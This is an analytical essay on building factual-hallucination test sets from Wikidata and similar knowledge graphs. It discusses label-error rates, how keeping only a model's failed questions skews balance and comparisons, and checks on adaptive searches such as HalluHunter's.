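Li also traced the errors to their sources, and not all of them were Wikidata's. For the George Eastman Museum, Wikidata had the correct founding year, 1947, but Li's program picked up 1905, the year the building went up. In other cases the value was defensible but answered a different question. For Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*, Wikidata listed the "creator" as Susse Frères, the foundry that cast it in bronze. Some answers were politically contested. Wikidata assigned Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands to Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it.

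### How accurate is Wikidata?

The formula needs a value for π, and no single figure will do, because the properties differ so much. Li published the shares of values that passed the web checks:

| Relation | Passed |
|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% |
| Film director | 67–100% |
| Founder | 75% |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% |
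| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

These figures are rough, since Li counts only about 120 web checks, or around a dozen per relation. Nine passes out of twelve would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere between 47% and 91%. The figures probably also overstate Wikidata's error rate, because many of the checked questions were ones the models had already failed, and that filter had concentrated the errors before Li counted them.

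*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate of the error rate in an unfiltered pool. The team built KGQAGen-10k, a set of 10,787 questions, from Wikidata. A language model wrote each question and its answer, and a query then confirmed that the answer was in the database. The team checked 300 of the questions by hand and found that 96% were factually accurate. The 4% error rate in that sample implies a true rate of roughly 2% to 7%. The subjects came from or near Wikipedia's list of its most important articles, which many people read and correct, so a pool of obscure subjects would probably have a higher error rate.

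Yuan and colleagues found that about 10% of the questions they checked were ambiguous or unsupported by Wikipedia, even after careful selection. A π between 3% and 10% therefore seems a reasonable starting assumption for a cleaned pool of mixed relations. At π = 10% and c = 1, a strong model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly would produce a set in which 53% of the questions were faulty.

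### Why older question sets look so much worse

Zhang and colleagues made KGQAGen-10k because they had found so many faults in earlier sets. Pairs of annotators judged more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets based on knowledge graphs, and settled disagreements by discussion. In the two most widely used sets, only 52% of the 100 WebQSP questions and 49.33% of the 300 CWQ questions they checked were correct. The average across all 16 sets was 57%. These figures describe the sets before any filtering for questions that a model gets wrong.

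Some of the errors come from the graph. WebQSP and CWQ use Freebase, a knowledge graph that closed in 2016, so some of their answers are out of date. WebQSP gives Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, though he left office that year. Other errors come from how the question was written or the answer was attached, and a more accurate database wouldn't fix them. The gold answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005, a year instead of a place. Another question asks what George Wilson does for a living without specifying which George Wilson, and another asks what to do in Atlanta today with kids.

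Zhang and colleagues don't report how many faults were of each kind. However, they judged 98.67% of the sampled answers correct in FreeBaseQA, which also uses Freebase. Its builders started with trivia questions that already had answers, matched them to the graph, and had people validate the matches. Some of its answers are still out of date. For example, FreeBaseQA lists Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as creative director of Chanel. But it could hardly have scored so well if Freebase itself were the main problem, so most of the faults in WebQSP and CWQ probably came from the wording and the annotation.

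Questions made from single, cleaned triples avoid many of these faults because the relation determines what kind of answer is expected. An estimated error rate of 50% would therefore be far too high for a set like HalluEditBench.

### Exams, SimpleQA and a low count

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. The organisers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. Reviewers later repaired 1,143 of the questions and set aside another 689 as uncertain. Eight models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, as one would expect if right answers had been marked wrong. This doesn't prove that the filter raised the share of errors, because expert questions are also hard to write and check, and nobody can compare the accepted questions with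 the ones that the models passed.

SimpleQA seems to have a lower error rate. Wei and colleagues designed it to be hard for the leading models of 2024, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. In their check of 1,000 questions, a person's answer disagreed with the gold answer 41 times, excluding grading errors. Some of those disagreements must have been the person's mistakes, so the check suggests label errors in at most about 4% of the questions, not counting any where the person gave the same wrong answer. Haas and colleagues nevertheless gave incorrect gold answers as a reason for making SimpleQA Verified. They cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 partly to correct an imbalance between topics, so the difference is not a count of errors.

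Faulty questions can also account for only a small share of models' wrong answers. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in Korean, sorted 5,808 wrong responses to three existing benchmarks by cause and attributed 342 of them, or 5.9%, to defective questions. Because the study counted responses, a defective question that many models failed appears many times. The formula gives about the same share for models that are right half the time on a pool with 3% label errors.

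### Finding the errors

The check for data errors has to come after the failure filter, because a sample of the unfiltered pool won't show how many of the kept questions are faulty. If 3% of the pool is faulty, a sample of 200 questions will contain about six bad ones, and the builder could reasonably call the pool clean. Yet a quarter of the answers in the published set might be wrong. Checking after the filter also takes less work, because fewer questions remain.

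The simplest way to find these errors is to check each answer against a second source. The builders of Google's FACTS Parametric test, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, also kept only questions that models find challenging, and they required explicit support in Wikipedia for every answer. This check is weaker for Wikidata questions because editors and automated programs have copied many facts between the two sites. A company's own website is a better source for its headquarters, and a film's credits are a better source for its screenwriter.

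Using language models to check the questions saves labour but misses errors. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check image labels, and counted a label as wrong if both flagged it. On filtered ImageNet images, 86% of the labels flagged by both were wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, both models flagged only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. A model with a search engine may do better on written facts, but a builder should test it on questions with known errors before relying on it.

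Patterns in other models' answers can help find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (NeurIPS 2025) assumes that a model's average score sums up its ability. It uses this assumption to work out how answers to a sound question should vary across models, and flags questions outside the expected range for experts to review. Li used a simpler version, dropping the roughly 15% of candidates that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

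Neither method helps much with a question that every model fails, because all the models would be marked wrong whether the gold answer is false or the fact is very obscure. For those questions, the builder has to read the models' replies. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the gold answer, the gold answer is suspect.

When models agree on an answer that differs from Wikidata's, how suspect the Wikidata answer is depends on how often models make the same mistake. Li measured this on obscure questions that two models both got wrong. Models from different companies gave the same wrong answer only 2% of the time on average, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time. Some pairs from different companies also agreed often. GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions they both got wrong, possibly because their training data is similar.

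In the earlier example, 30 of the 127 surviving questions were label errors. Suppose a second model, like the first, gives the true answer to 90% of the label errors, and fails 80 of the 97 sound questions. Both models would then give the true answer to about 24 of the label errors. If they share 2% of their mistakes, they also give the same wrong answer to about 2 sound questions, so nearly every question the search flags is a real label error. If they share 38%, they do so on about 30 sound questions, and most flags are false alarms. In practice the search will find fewer than 24 label errors, because they are probably most common among obscure subjects, where fewer models give the true answer.

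A person should check the flagged questions. Deleting them automatically would also remove hallucinations that many models share, which are among the most interesting a test can contain.

Strict checking can remove most of a set. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed and kept only the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled object and nothing else on the list. The average accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% to 44%, but the verified set was still hard, since the same models averaged 79% on all the validation images. Questions from Wikidata should lose a smaller share, because many of the discarded images were correctly labelled but showed several objects.

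### What a sample of 200 can tell

Once the flagged questions are fixed, a random sample of the rest gives an error rate to publish with the set. With 200 questions, the 95% intervals are:

| Label errors found | Estimated rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–2% |
| 12 | 6% | 3–10% |
| 48 | 24% | 19–30% |
| 122 | 61% | 54–68% |

Checking 200 questions is enough to tell a usable set from a bad one, but not to tell a 5% error rate from an 8% one. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions. At three minutes per question, checking 200 takes ten hours, and checking all 2,000 in a set the size of HalluEditBench's would take 100. For a set that other researchers will use for years, the full check seems worth the time.

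The ranges don't account for mistakes by the checker. When Guo tested the image annotator on labels with a known status, the annotator accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones and rejected none of the right ones. If someone checking facts missed errors at the same rate, an observed error rate of 24% would mean a true rate of about 34%. It is safer to have the checker look up each answer before seeing the gold answer or the model's reply, and to include some questions with known errors to measure how many the checker misses. Unclear cases need a separate count, as the wide range for ImageNet-A shows.

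A sample of 200 is also too small to show which domains have more errors. It has about 22 questions from each of the nine domains, and if five of those 22 are errors, the domain's true error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 43%.

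## How should the facts be spread across topics?

A random draw from Wikidata would consist largely of records about scholarly articles, so builders choose how many facts to take from each topic. Most set these numbers before they test the model. Keeping only the questions the model gets wrong then changes the balance, because few questions remain from the topics it does well on and many remain from the rest. It is better to set how many wrongly answered questions to include from each topic and to record how often the model failed on each topic, so that later users can weight the results for their own purpose.

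### What a random draw contains

About a third of Wikidata's items are records of scholarly articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026). Each article has many triples. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) counts 303 million statements with the property "cites work" and 149 million with "author name string", but only 831,000 with "spouse". A test set drawn at random from Wikidata's triples would have about 365 "cites work" triples for every "spouse" triple.

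The mix of topics in a test set also depends on where the builder gets the data. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation finished moving scholarly articles out of Wikidata's main query service and into a separate one. A full download of Wikidata still includes them, so the same sampling program could produce very different test sets from the download and the main query service.

Much of the remaining data is unsuitable for questions. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of knowledge editing, started from a full Wikidata download with 113.7 million items and 12,300 properties. It dropped items that had no English label or whose descriptions contained certain keywords, which left 29.9 million. It kept about 2,400 properties after removing those that point to images, web addresses and identifiers. Requiring an English label makes sense for questions in English, but it removes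 subjects labelled only in other languages.

The coverage of people is uneven too. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined 6.5 million people. About 80% had a recorded sex or gender, and of those, 71% were male and 29% female. Only 28% had a recorded birthplace and 38% a citizenship. A test set that asks where people were born can therefore use fewer than a third of them, probably the better-known ones. Only 1.2% had a recorded ethnicity, which makes gaps between ethnic groups hard to measure.

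Data quality can differ greatly between regions even when they have similar numbers of items. *SQuIREL* (2026) compared 852 Brazilian and 901 French oil paintings. Most of the Brazilian ones had almost no references and few links to other items, while the French ones varied widely. The typical Brazilian painting scored higher on some other measures, including connections to outside sources. But a builder who keeps only facts with references, to guard against label errors, would end up with mostly French paintings.

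Coverage also varies by language and period. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* (2026) used Wikidata to trace teachers and students back from winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. It describes the coverage as skewed towards scholarship in English, German and French, and much denser for modern times than for the Middle Ages.

Builders define their own topics because taking equal numbers of facts from each of Wikidata's classes would fill a test set with odd items from tiny classes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) found that the top-level classes differ enormously in size, and that those outside the 10,000 largest hold fewer than ten items each.

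### How builders divide the questions

The five test sets below use different rules:

| Test set | Groups | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| HalluEditBench | 26 topics in 9 domains | At least 100 triples collected per topic |
| HalluHunter | 3 domains with 5 topics each | 200 questions per topic, for each question type and round |
| KGHaluBench | Types of entity, sorted by how common they are | Less common types first |
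| UniEdit | 25 domains in 5 sectors | 30,000 subjects per domain |
| FACT-BENCH | 20 domains | 1,000 triples per domain, half popular and half obscure |

HalluEditBench's minimum ensures that every topic has some triples, but there is no maximum, so large topics can still dominate the test set. The minimum may also be too low for a strong model. If a topic has 100 questions and the model answers 90 correctly, only 10 are left for the test set.

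HalluHunter's equal quotas make its three domains (humanities, social science and STEM) easy to compare. They also give every topic equal weight regardless of how often people ask about it, which is a choice about what the test should measure.

KGHaluBench varies its entity types without using quotas. Robertson and colleagues draw a random batch of entities and sort their types into very common (such as humans), common (such as businesses) and uncommon (such as paintings). They then work through the batch starting with the least common types, so that people don't dominate the test. They skip any entity with fewer than three usable facts or a missing popularity figure, so poorly documented entities still tend to be left out.

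To adjust for tests that turn out harder than others, Robertson and colleagues estimate the difficulty D of each question:

D = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

Q is the average difficulty of the three relations in the question, P is the popularity of its subject on a scale from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply D rises. They then scale the model's accuracy on the whole test:

weighted accuracy = accuracy × (average D of this test / average D of all tests)

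A model that scores 45% on a test 4% harder than average would get a weighted accuracy of 46.8%.

The weighting has little effect in practice. Robertson and colleagues gave 25 models ten tests of 150 questions each. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across tests averaged 2.57 points, and weighting reduced this only to 2.45. The difficulty estimates are too rough to do much better. Their correlation with the models' actual scores was about −0.4, which would explain around 16% of the variation and reduce the standard deviation to about 2.36 at best. Weighting also multiplies the whole score by one number, so it can't correct an imbalance between topics.

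Chen and colleagues try to prevent repetition within each domain. GPT-4 wrote keywords for each of the 25 domains, and a search engine found items whose labels or descriptions contained them. The program then drew subjects one at a time, giving each candidate the weight

w = relevance / γ^s

Relevance is how well the candidate fits the domain, s is its total similarity to the subjects already drawn, and γ is a constant. If γ were 2, a candidate with a total similarity of 3 would have an eighth of its original weight. This weighting makes a long run of near-identical subjects, such as hundreds of asteroids, less likely. The program took one triple at random from each subject. The finished set has 311,000 entries, fewer than the 750,000 subjects drawn, partly because some subjects had no usable triple.

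For FACT-BENCH, Yuan and colleagues merged 99 subject categories from Freebase into 20 domains. They ranked the triples in each domain by the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2021, then took 500 from the most-viewed quarter and 500 from the least-viewed quarter. This gives a clear contrast between popular and obscure facts, but it leaves out the middle half, so the overall score doesn't describe facts of ordinary popularity.

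### How the failure filter undoes the balance

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions on geography and 1,000 on art, and the model answers 90% of the first and 40% of the second correctly. A researcher then tests a correction method on the failures:

| | Geography | Art | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failed, so kept | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Corrected by the method | 80 (80%) | 240 (40%) | 320 |

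The pool was balanced between the two topics, but 86% of the facts left after filtering are about art. The pooled score is 320 out of 700, or 46%, while the average of the two topic scores is 60%.

Both numbers are right, but they measure different things. The pooled score is the chance that the method corrects a randomly chosen failure from this pool, so researchers need it to know how many of this model's errors the method removes. To know whether the method works across many subjects, they need the average over topics, which measures how well it does on a typical topic, however many failures that topic has.

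Neither number fits a particular use unless people's questions happen to be spread in the same way. For a stated use, let u be the share of users' questions on a topic, f the share of those that the model fails, and s the share of the failures that the method corrects. With sums over all topics, the expected score is

Σ(u × f × s) / Σ(u × f)

On a travel website, 70% of questions might be about geography and 30% about art. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would fail 70 on geography and 180 on art. The method would correct 56 of the geography errors and 72 of the art errors, for a total of 128 out of 250, or 51%. The 60% average would be right only if users asked six times as many questions about geography as about art.

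The formula uses the failure rate f for each topic, so a builder should publish these rates along with the questions. Ideally f would be measured on users' own questions, because Wikidata's obscure subjects make the pool harder than ordinary use, perhaps by much more in some topics than in others.

Once the failure rates are recorded, the builder can take the same number of survivors from every topic and let later users weight the topics. In the example, getting 77 survivors per topic takes about 770 questions on geography and 130 on art. If a model answers 98% of a topic's questions correctly, the builder would need about 3,850 questions, and some topics won't have that many clean triples. In that case, the builder can merge the topic with a related one or publish fewer survivors for it.

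Equal quotas also increase the influence of label errors. In topics the model does well on, these errors make up a larger share of the facts it appears to get wrong, so the topics with the fewest failures need the most checking.

UniEdit has a different problem because it leaves out the failure filter. Chen and colleagues compared editing methods across domains. On questions related to the edited fact, every method did better in the natural sciences and humanities than in the social and applied sciences. They suggest that a model can use a new fact more easily in domains that its training data covers well.

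But the models could already answer many of the related questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.81% on them before any edit, 51.89% after edits with GRACE, and 51.38% after edits with ROME, so these two methods barely changed the overall score. Their scores may differ between domains only because the model could already answer more questions in some domains than in others. Checking this would require each domain's score before editing.

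### How precise is a topic's score?

A set of 2,000 questions sounds large, but over 26 topics it comes to about 77 each. The 95% margin of error for a score s on n questions is roughly

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

For a score of 60%, this gives:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (the whole set) | ±2 points |
| 222 (one of 9 equal domains) | ±6 points |
| 77 (one of 26 equal topics) | ±11 points |

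A comparison between two topics has a margin of error of about 15 points, and picking out the best and worst topics is even riskier. If a method's true score were 60% on all 26 topics, chance alone would typically produce a best topic near 71% and a worst near 49%, so a chart of the results would seem to show strengths and weaknesses that don't exist.

Large gaps between domains can still exceed the margin of error. In HalluEditBench, ICE's locality scores on Llama3-8B differed by about 30 points between places and art. Even with only 50 questions per domain, the margin of error on that difference would be about 18 points.

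These margins assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If an editing method fails on the highest point of one country, it may well fail on the highest point of another. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the margin for 77 questions grows from ±11 to ±16 points. A researcher can also estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing whole relations at random, instead of single questions, and recalculating the score each time.

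For a margin of error of ±5 points in every topic, a builder needs about 370 independent questions per topic, or about 9,600 for 26 topics. Huang and colleagues collected more failures than that from each of their three models, though probably not in equal numbers per topic. Testing an editing method on 9,600 questions would take nearly five times as long as testing it on 2,000. Reporting results for the nine domains, and using the topics only to ensure variety, would require fewer questions.

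### Equal topics can still be unequal

Two topics with the same number of questions may differ in how well known their subjects are. PopQA attaches page-view counts to its questions, and Head-to-Tail sorts its subjects into popular, middling and obscure groups. Models do much worse on obscure subjects in both datasets, and in FACT-BENCH.

The failure filter shifts every topic towards obscure subjects, but by different amounts. Suppose a topic has 500 questions about popular subjects and 500 about obscure ones, and the model answers 80% and 30% of them correctly, respectively. The filter keeps 100 popular questions and 350 obscure ones, so 78% of the remaining questions are obscure. A topic where the model does equally well on both groups would stay evenly split.

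A method can score differently on two topics just because one has a larger share of popular subjects. Suppose a method corrects 70% of the model's errors on popular subjects and 50% on obscure ones, whatever the topic. If popular subjects make up 20% of the facts kept for one topic and 60% for another, the method will score 54% on the first and 62% on the second.

Even the equal split in FACT-BENCH doesn't fully solve the problem, because Yuan and colleagues ranked popularity separately within each domain. A film ranked as obscure may have more readers than a mineral ranked as popular. A single cutoff would make "popular" mean the same in every domain, but might leave some domains with hardly any popular subjects.

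Page views are also an imperfect measure of how much a model's training data covers a subject. A news event can bring many readers to an article in one year without adding much text about its subject. Robertson and colleagues combine page views with six other figures, including the length of the Wikipedia article and the number of links, references and external identifiers. They set the weights using results from 34 models. The combined measure is probably more reliable than one year's views, but it needs data that obscure entities often lack.

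The mix of relations within each topic also matters. In FACT-BENCH, models did well on properties related to countries and badly on those related to dates. A geography topic made mostly of questions like "Which country is this lake in?" will therefore look easier than a history topic full of founding years, and swapping the relations could reverse that result.

A fact's relation usually determines its answer type too. Of FACT-BENCH's 134 properties, 90 have text answers, 22 have dates and 22 have numbers. Models did worse on dates and numbers, and graders make different mistakes on them than on names.

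A set of 2,000 questions is too small to balance topic, popularity and answer type all at once. Using 26 topics, two levels of popularity and three answer types would give 156 combinations, with only about 13 questions each. A workable compromise is to set quotas for topic and popularity, which gives 52 combinations of about 38 questions, and to limit how many questions in a topic can share a relation. If the builder also publishes the relation, answer type and page views for each question, researchers can check whether a difference between topics remains after accounting for these properties.

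### HalluHunter's search for weak spots

HalluHunter's adaptive search pulls in the opposite direction. It starts with a balanced random round and then concentrates on whatever the model gets wrong. For every question in the last round, the program chooses the next triple as follows:

1. With a probability of 20%, it picks a triple whose relation the model has answered correctly less than 40% of the time.
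2. Otherwise, if the model got the last question wrong, it finds the ten subjects most similar to that question's subject, judging by their links in the graph, and picks a triple about one of them.
3. Otherwise, it picks a triple at random.

The program never uses the same triple twice in a search. The share of random questions falls as the model does worse. The models averaged about 60% in the first round, so roughly 48% of the next questions would be random. At the last round's average of 37%, only about 30% would be.

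*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* reports the median accuracy over nine models and three question types:

| Round | Humanities | Social science | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.712 | 0.699 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.478 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 0.439 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.384 | 0.373 |

More than half of each drop came in the first adaptive round. The medians also combine question types with very different results, because guessing keeps scores up on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In the humanities, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 65.8% on yes-or-no questions and from 50.8% to 9.1% on open ones.

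The search gives a builder more failures per question. The nine models answered about 44% of the open questions correctly in the random round. (The paper's text gives 37.4%, but that matches only its STEM results.) By the fifth round they answered about one in eight correctly. Collecting 2,000 failures would take about 3,500 questions at the first rate and 2,300 at the second. Saving 1,200 questions is worth little when each one costs a fraction of a cent, though the search would save more with a model that rarely fails.

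An adaptive search could get stuck in a few parts of the graph, so the researchers measured coverage, the share of unused entities that are directly linked to at least one entity in the questions. After 5,000 questions, coverage averaged 0.473 for the adaptive search and 0.406 for random sampling. The adaptive search had higher coverage in STEM and the humanities. In social science, it was level with random sampling on yes-or-no questions and lower on the other two types, with 0.486 against 0.563 on open questions.

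This is weak evidence that the questions are varied, because a few entities with many links can raise coverage even if most of the questions use the same relation. The random figures are also odd. More random questions should normally reach more of the graph, but for multiple-choice questions in STEM, 5,000 random questions had a coverage of 0.250, while the 1,000 in the starting round had 0.306. Counting the different relations and topics in each round would be a better check.

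Coverage of the graph also depends on the search settings. Lowering the threshold for a weak relation from 40% to 30% reduced coverage from 0.471 to 0.417. Final accuracy barely changed (from 0.373 to 0.371), so the narrower search did not find noticeably more errors.

### Are the weak spots real?

The adaptive search draws more questions from relations with low measured accuracy. Accuracy can be low because the model is bad at the relation, but also because the gold answers are faulty or the model's answers are hard to grade, and the search can't distinguish these cases. An ordinary failure filter keeps questions with these grading problems, but the adaptive search also adds more like them. HalluHunter's grader makes this worse because it often rejects right answers to open questions.

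The paper reports prime factors as a weakness of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered 260 of 831 questions on them correctly (31%). The paper's example triple, (13, prime factor, 91), is backwards, since 13 is a prime factor of 91. If the program stored its triples that way, the test could include a question asking for a prime factor of 13, with 91 as the expected answer.

Multiple-choice questions about prime factors can also have more than one correct answer. HalluHunter takes the wrong options from other triples with the same relation, and small primes divide many numbers. A question about 30 might have 5 as its gold answer and offer 2 and 3 as wrong options, although both are prime factors of 30. To prevent this, the program would have to check each wrong option against all of the number's prime factors.

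But faulty questions probably don't explain the whole result. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored about 60% on prime factors, which would be unlikely if most of the gold answers were wrong. If the questions were comparable, faults could account for at most about 40 of the 69 points that Haiku lost. The rest would come from a real weakness or from Haiku's replies being harder to grade.

GPT-4o's weak relations were binding energy (74 of 287 correct) and mass excess (69 of 291), two measured properties of atomic nuclei. These answers are hard to grade because the same value can take several forms. The binding energy of helium-4 is about 28.3 million electronvolts for the whole nucleus, or 7.1 million for each of its four particles. A question that doesn't specify the total or the per-particle figure has two defensible answers, and a reply may also use a different unit or fewer digits.

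Many of GPT-4o's errors on these questions may still be genuine, but they reveal little about its grasp of physics because the values come from long tables that a physicist would look up. Wikidata has many such facts because they are easy to import in bulk, and the search found them because models rarely memorise them. If a builder accepted the search results unchanged, the physics topic would consist largely of these values.

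By the fifth round, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.9% on yes-or-no questions in social science, which is another warning sign. HalluHunter makes half of these questions true and half false, so guessing should give about 50%. Faulty gold answers could push a score below that level, but so could abstentions, which HalluHunter counts as wrong and which were common for this model in KGHaluBench.

Checking the failures by hand could settle much of this. The paper includes instructions for annotators to look up 100 of them in reliable sources and mark each as a real error or a correct answer, but it doesn't report the results.

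A builder who uses adaptive search should therefore read perhaps 20 failures from each relation the search marks as weak before drawing more questions from that relation. A limit on questions per relation would have kept prime factors well below 831 questions. The builder should calculate each topic's failure rate only from the random first round, because later rounds select questions that the model is likely to get wrong.

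## What can scores on such a set be compared with?

A test set built from a model's failures is good for comparing that model before and after an attempt to correct it. Its scores are a poor measure of how often the model hallucinates overall, and they can make the model look far worse than another that is equally good. Measuring the overall rate or comparing different models also requires questions that the model answers correctly.

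### What a starting score of 0% measures

Suppose an editing method raises Llama3-8B's score on its HalluEditBench questions from 0% to 60%. The method has repaired 60% of those failures, minus any that the unedited model would get right on a retest. Huang and colleagues can rank editing methods this way because every method is applied to the same model and tested on the same questions.

Any model scores 0% on a test set of its own failures, whether it failed 5% of the pool or 95%, so the 0% contains no information about the model. The failure rate determines how much fixing those failures raises accuracy on the whole pool. Fixing 60% of them adds about 40 points for a model that failed 66% of the pool, but only 6 points for one that failed 10%.

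### Two equally good models

Suppose that models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and that half of their errors coincide. Both are right on 700 questions and both are wrong on 100. Each also misses 100 that the other gets right. Their scores depend on which questions the builder keeps:

| Questions kept | Number | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
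| Those A failed | 200 | 0% | 50% |
| Those B failed | 200 | 50% | 0% |
| Those both failed | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Those at least one failed | 300 | 33% | 33% |

B's 50% score on A's failures measures only how much the two models' errors overlap. A much weaker model would also beat A on this set. If it answered 60% of the pool correctly and missed 140 of A's 200 failures, it would score 30% on the set, while A would score 0%.

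The same thing happens when researchers test a new model on questions that an old one got wrong. A new model that scores 50% on them could still hallucinate as often as the old one overall, because the set leaves out questions that only the new model gets wrong.

### Sets filtered against one model

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias with 18 language models and four existing test sets. Two of the sets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. To filter a set, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, dropped the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this over several rounds. They did this with each of the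 18 models and tested all the models on each filtered set.

Filtering with a stronger model generally made the questions harder for all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair sets, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same base model, and none rose. Some of the other changes in rank are probably due to chance, since scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few questions could change a model's place.

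The models in this experiment were small by current standards, and the tasks weren't factual recall. The bias is probably larger in a factual failure set, though, because that set is filtered using the tested model's own answers. Phang and colleagues filtered with one trained copy of a model and tested another, and they advise against using the filtering model to judge how hard a set is.

SimpleQA had a milder filter. Its question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong, so a question that three models answered correctly could stay in. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four models with the older GPT-3.5 so that the set would include some easier questions.

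They then tested Anthropic's models to check whether the set was hard only for OpenAI's. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, so the questions were hard for both. This doesn't show that the two scores can be compared fairly, because the filter may still have lowered GPT-4o's score by several points. Which model scores higher also depends on how abstentions are counted. Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%, and of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%.

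### Choosing questions for several models

HalluEditBench builds a separate test set for each model from the facts that model gets wrong. Scores can be compared between methods on the same model, but not directly between models, because the sets differ in difficulty. The facts a stronger model gets wrong are likely to be more obscure, so a method that repairs 60% of them may have done more than one that repairs 60% of a weaker model's errors.

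A builder can instead keep only the questions that all the models failed. Every model then starts at 0% on the same questions, which is useful for comparing how easily different models can be edited. However, the set is much smaller, with 100 questions in the example above, and a larger share of its labels are wrong, as Guo found with photographs.

Keeping the questions that A or B failed allows a fair comparison between those two models, which both score 33%, but not with a third model that wasn't used in the filtering. Suppose model C also answers 80% of the pool correctly, and 150 of its 200 errors are among the 300 questions kept. It would score 50% and look better than A and B, because the filter removed 50 of its errors and none of theirs.

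SimpleQA Verified uses a version of this rule. In the last step, Haas and colleagues cut the set from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by dropping questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, fell from 58.4 to 55.6, about the drop expected if it had answered nearly all of the 73 dropped questions correctly. Using models from three companies spreads the disadvantage among them, but a model from a fourth company may still benefit.

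Google's FACTS Parametric test avoids this by filtering questions with models that it doesn't compare. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, it keeps questions that five open-weight models (ones anyone can download) all failed, and its main ranking covers only commercial models. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used a search engine to draft the answers, and three people then checked each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the replies. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 76.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.2%, while GPT-5 scored about 56%.

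A panel of judges from three companies gave the same ranking, so Gemini's grading probably didn't favor Gemini models. The panel's agreement doesn't rule out a bias from the provisional answers, but a separate test suggests any such bias is small. On questions that the testing company Artificial Analysis wrote, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 39%, about the same gap as on Google's test.

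In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, in order to remove faulty questions. But stronger models also make real errors that weaker ones avoid, and this rule drops those questions too. Suppose a weaker model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and a stronger one gets 800, and the weaker model is right on 80 of the questions the stronger one misses. Dropping those 80 questions changes the scores from 70% and 80% to 67% and 87%, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 20.

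That distortion matters less for estimating the size of other models, but it affects the reference models. Li leaves one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of the size estimates because the selection inflated its score on the sixth tier.

An unfiltered shared set is best for comparing models. The difference between A's and B's scores depends only on the 200 questions where one is right and the other wrong, and with 1,000 questions in total, the margin of error on that difference is about ±3 points. The same answers can also supply the failure sets for editing tests, and later users can test a new model on the same questions.

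### Facts the model already knows

A hallucination detector flags answers as likely to be false. If a test set contains only answers the model got wrong, a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score. Measuring its false alarms requires testing it on correct answers too.

False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false answers but also flags 20% of right ones. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, the detector raises 180 correct alarms and 160 false ones. If the model is right on 950, the detector still catches 90% of false answers, but it raises 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so about four alarms in five are mistaken.

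The known facts should match the failures in topic, relation and popularity. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by flagging every question about an obscure person or a founding year.

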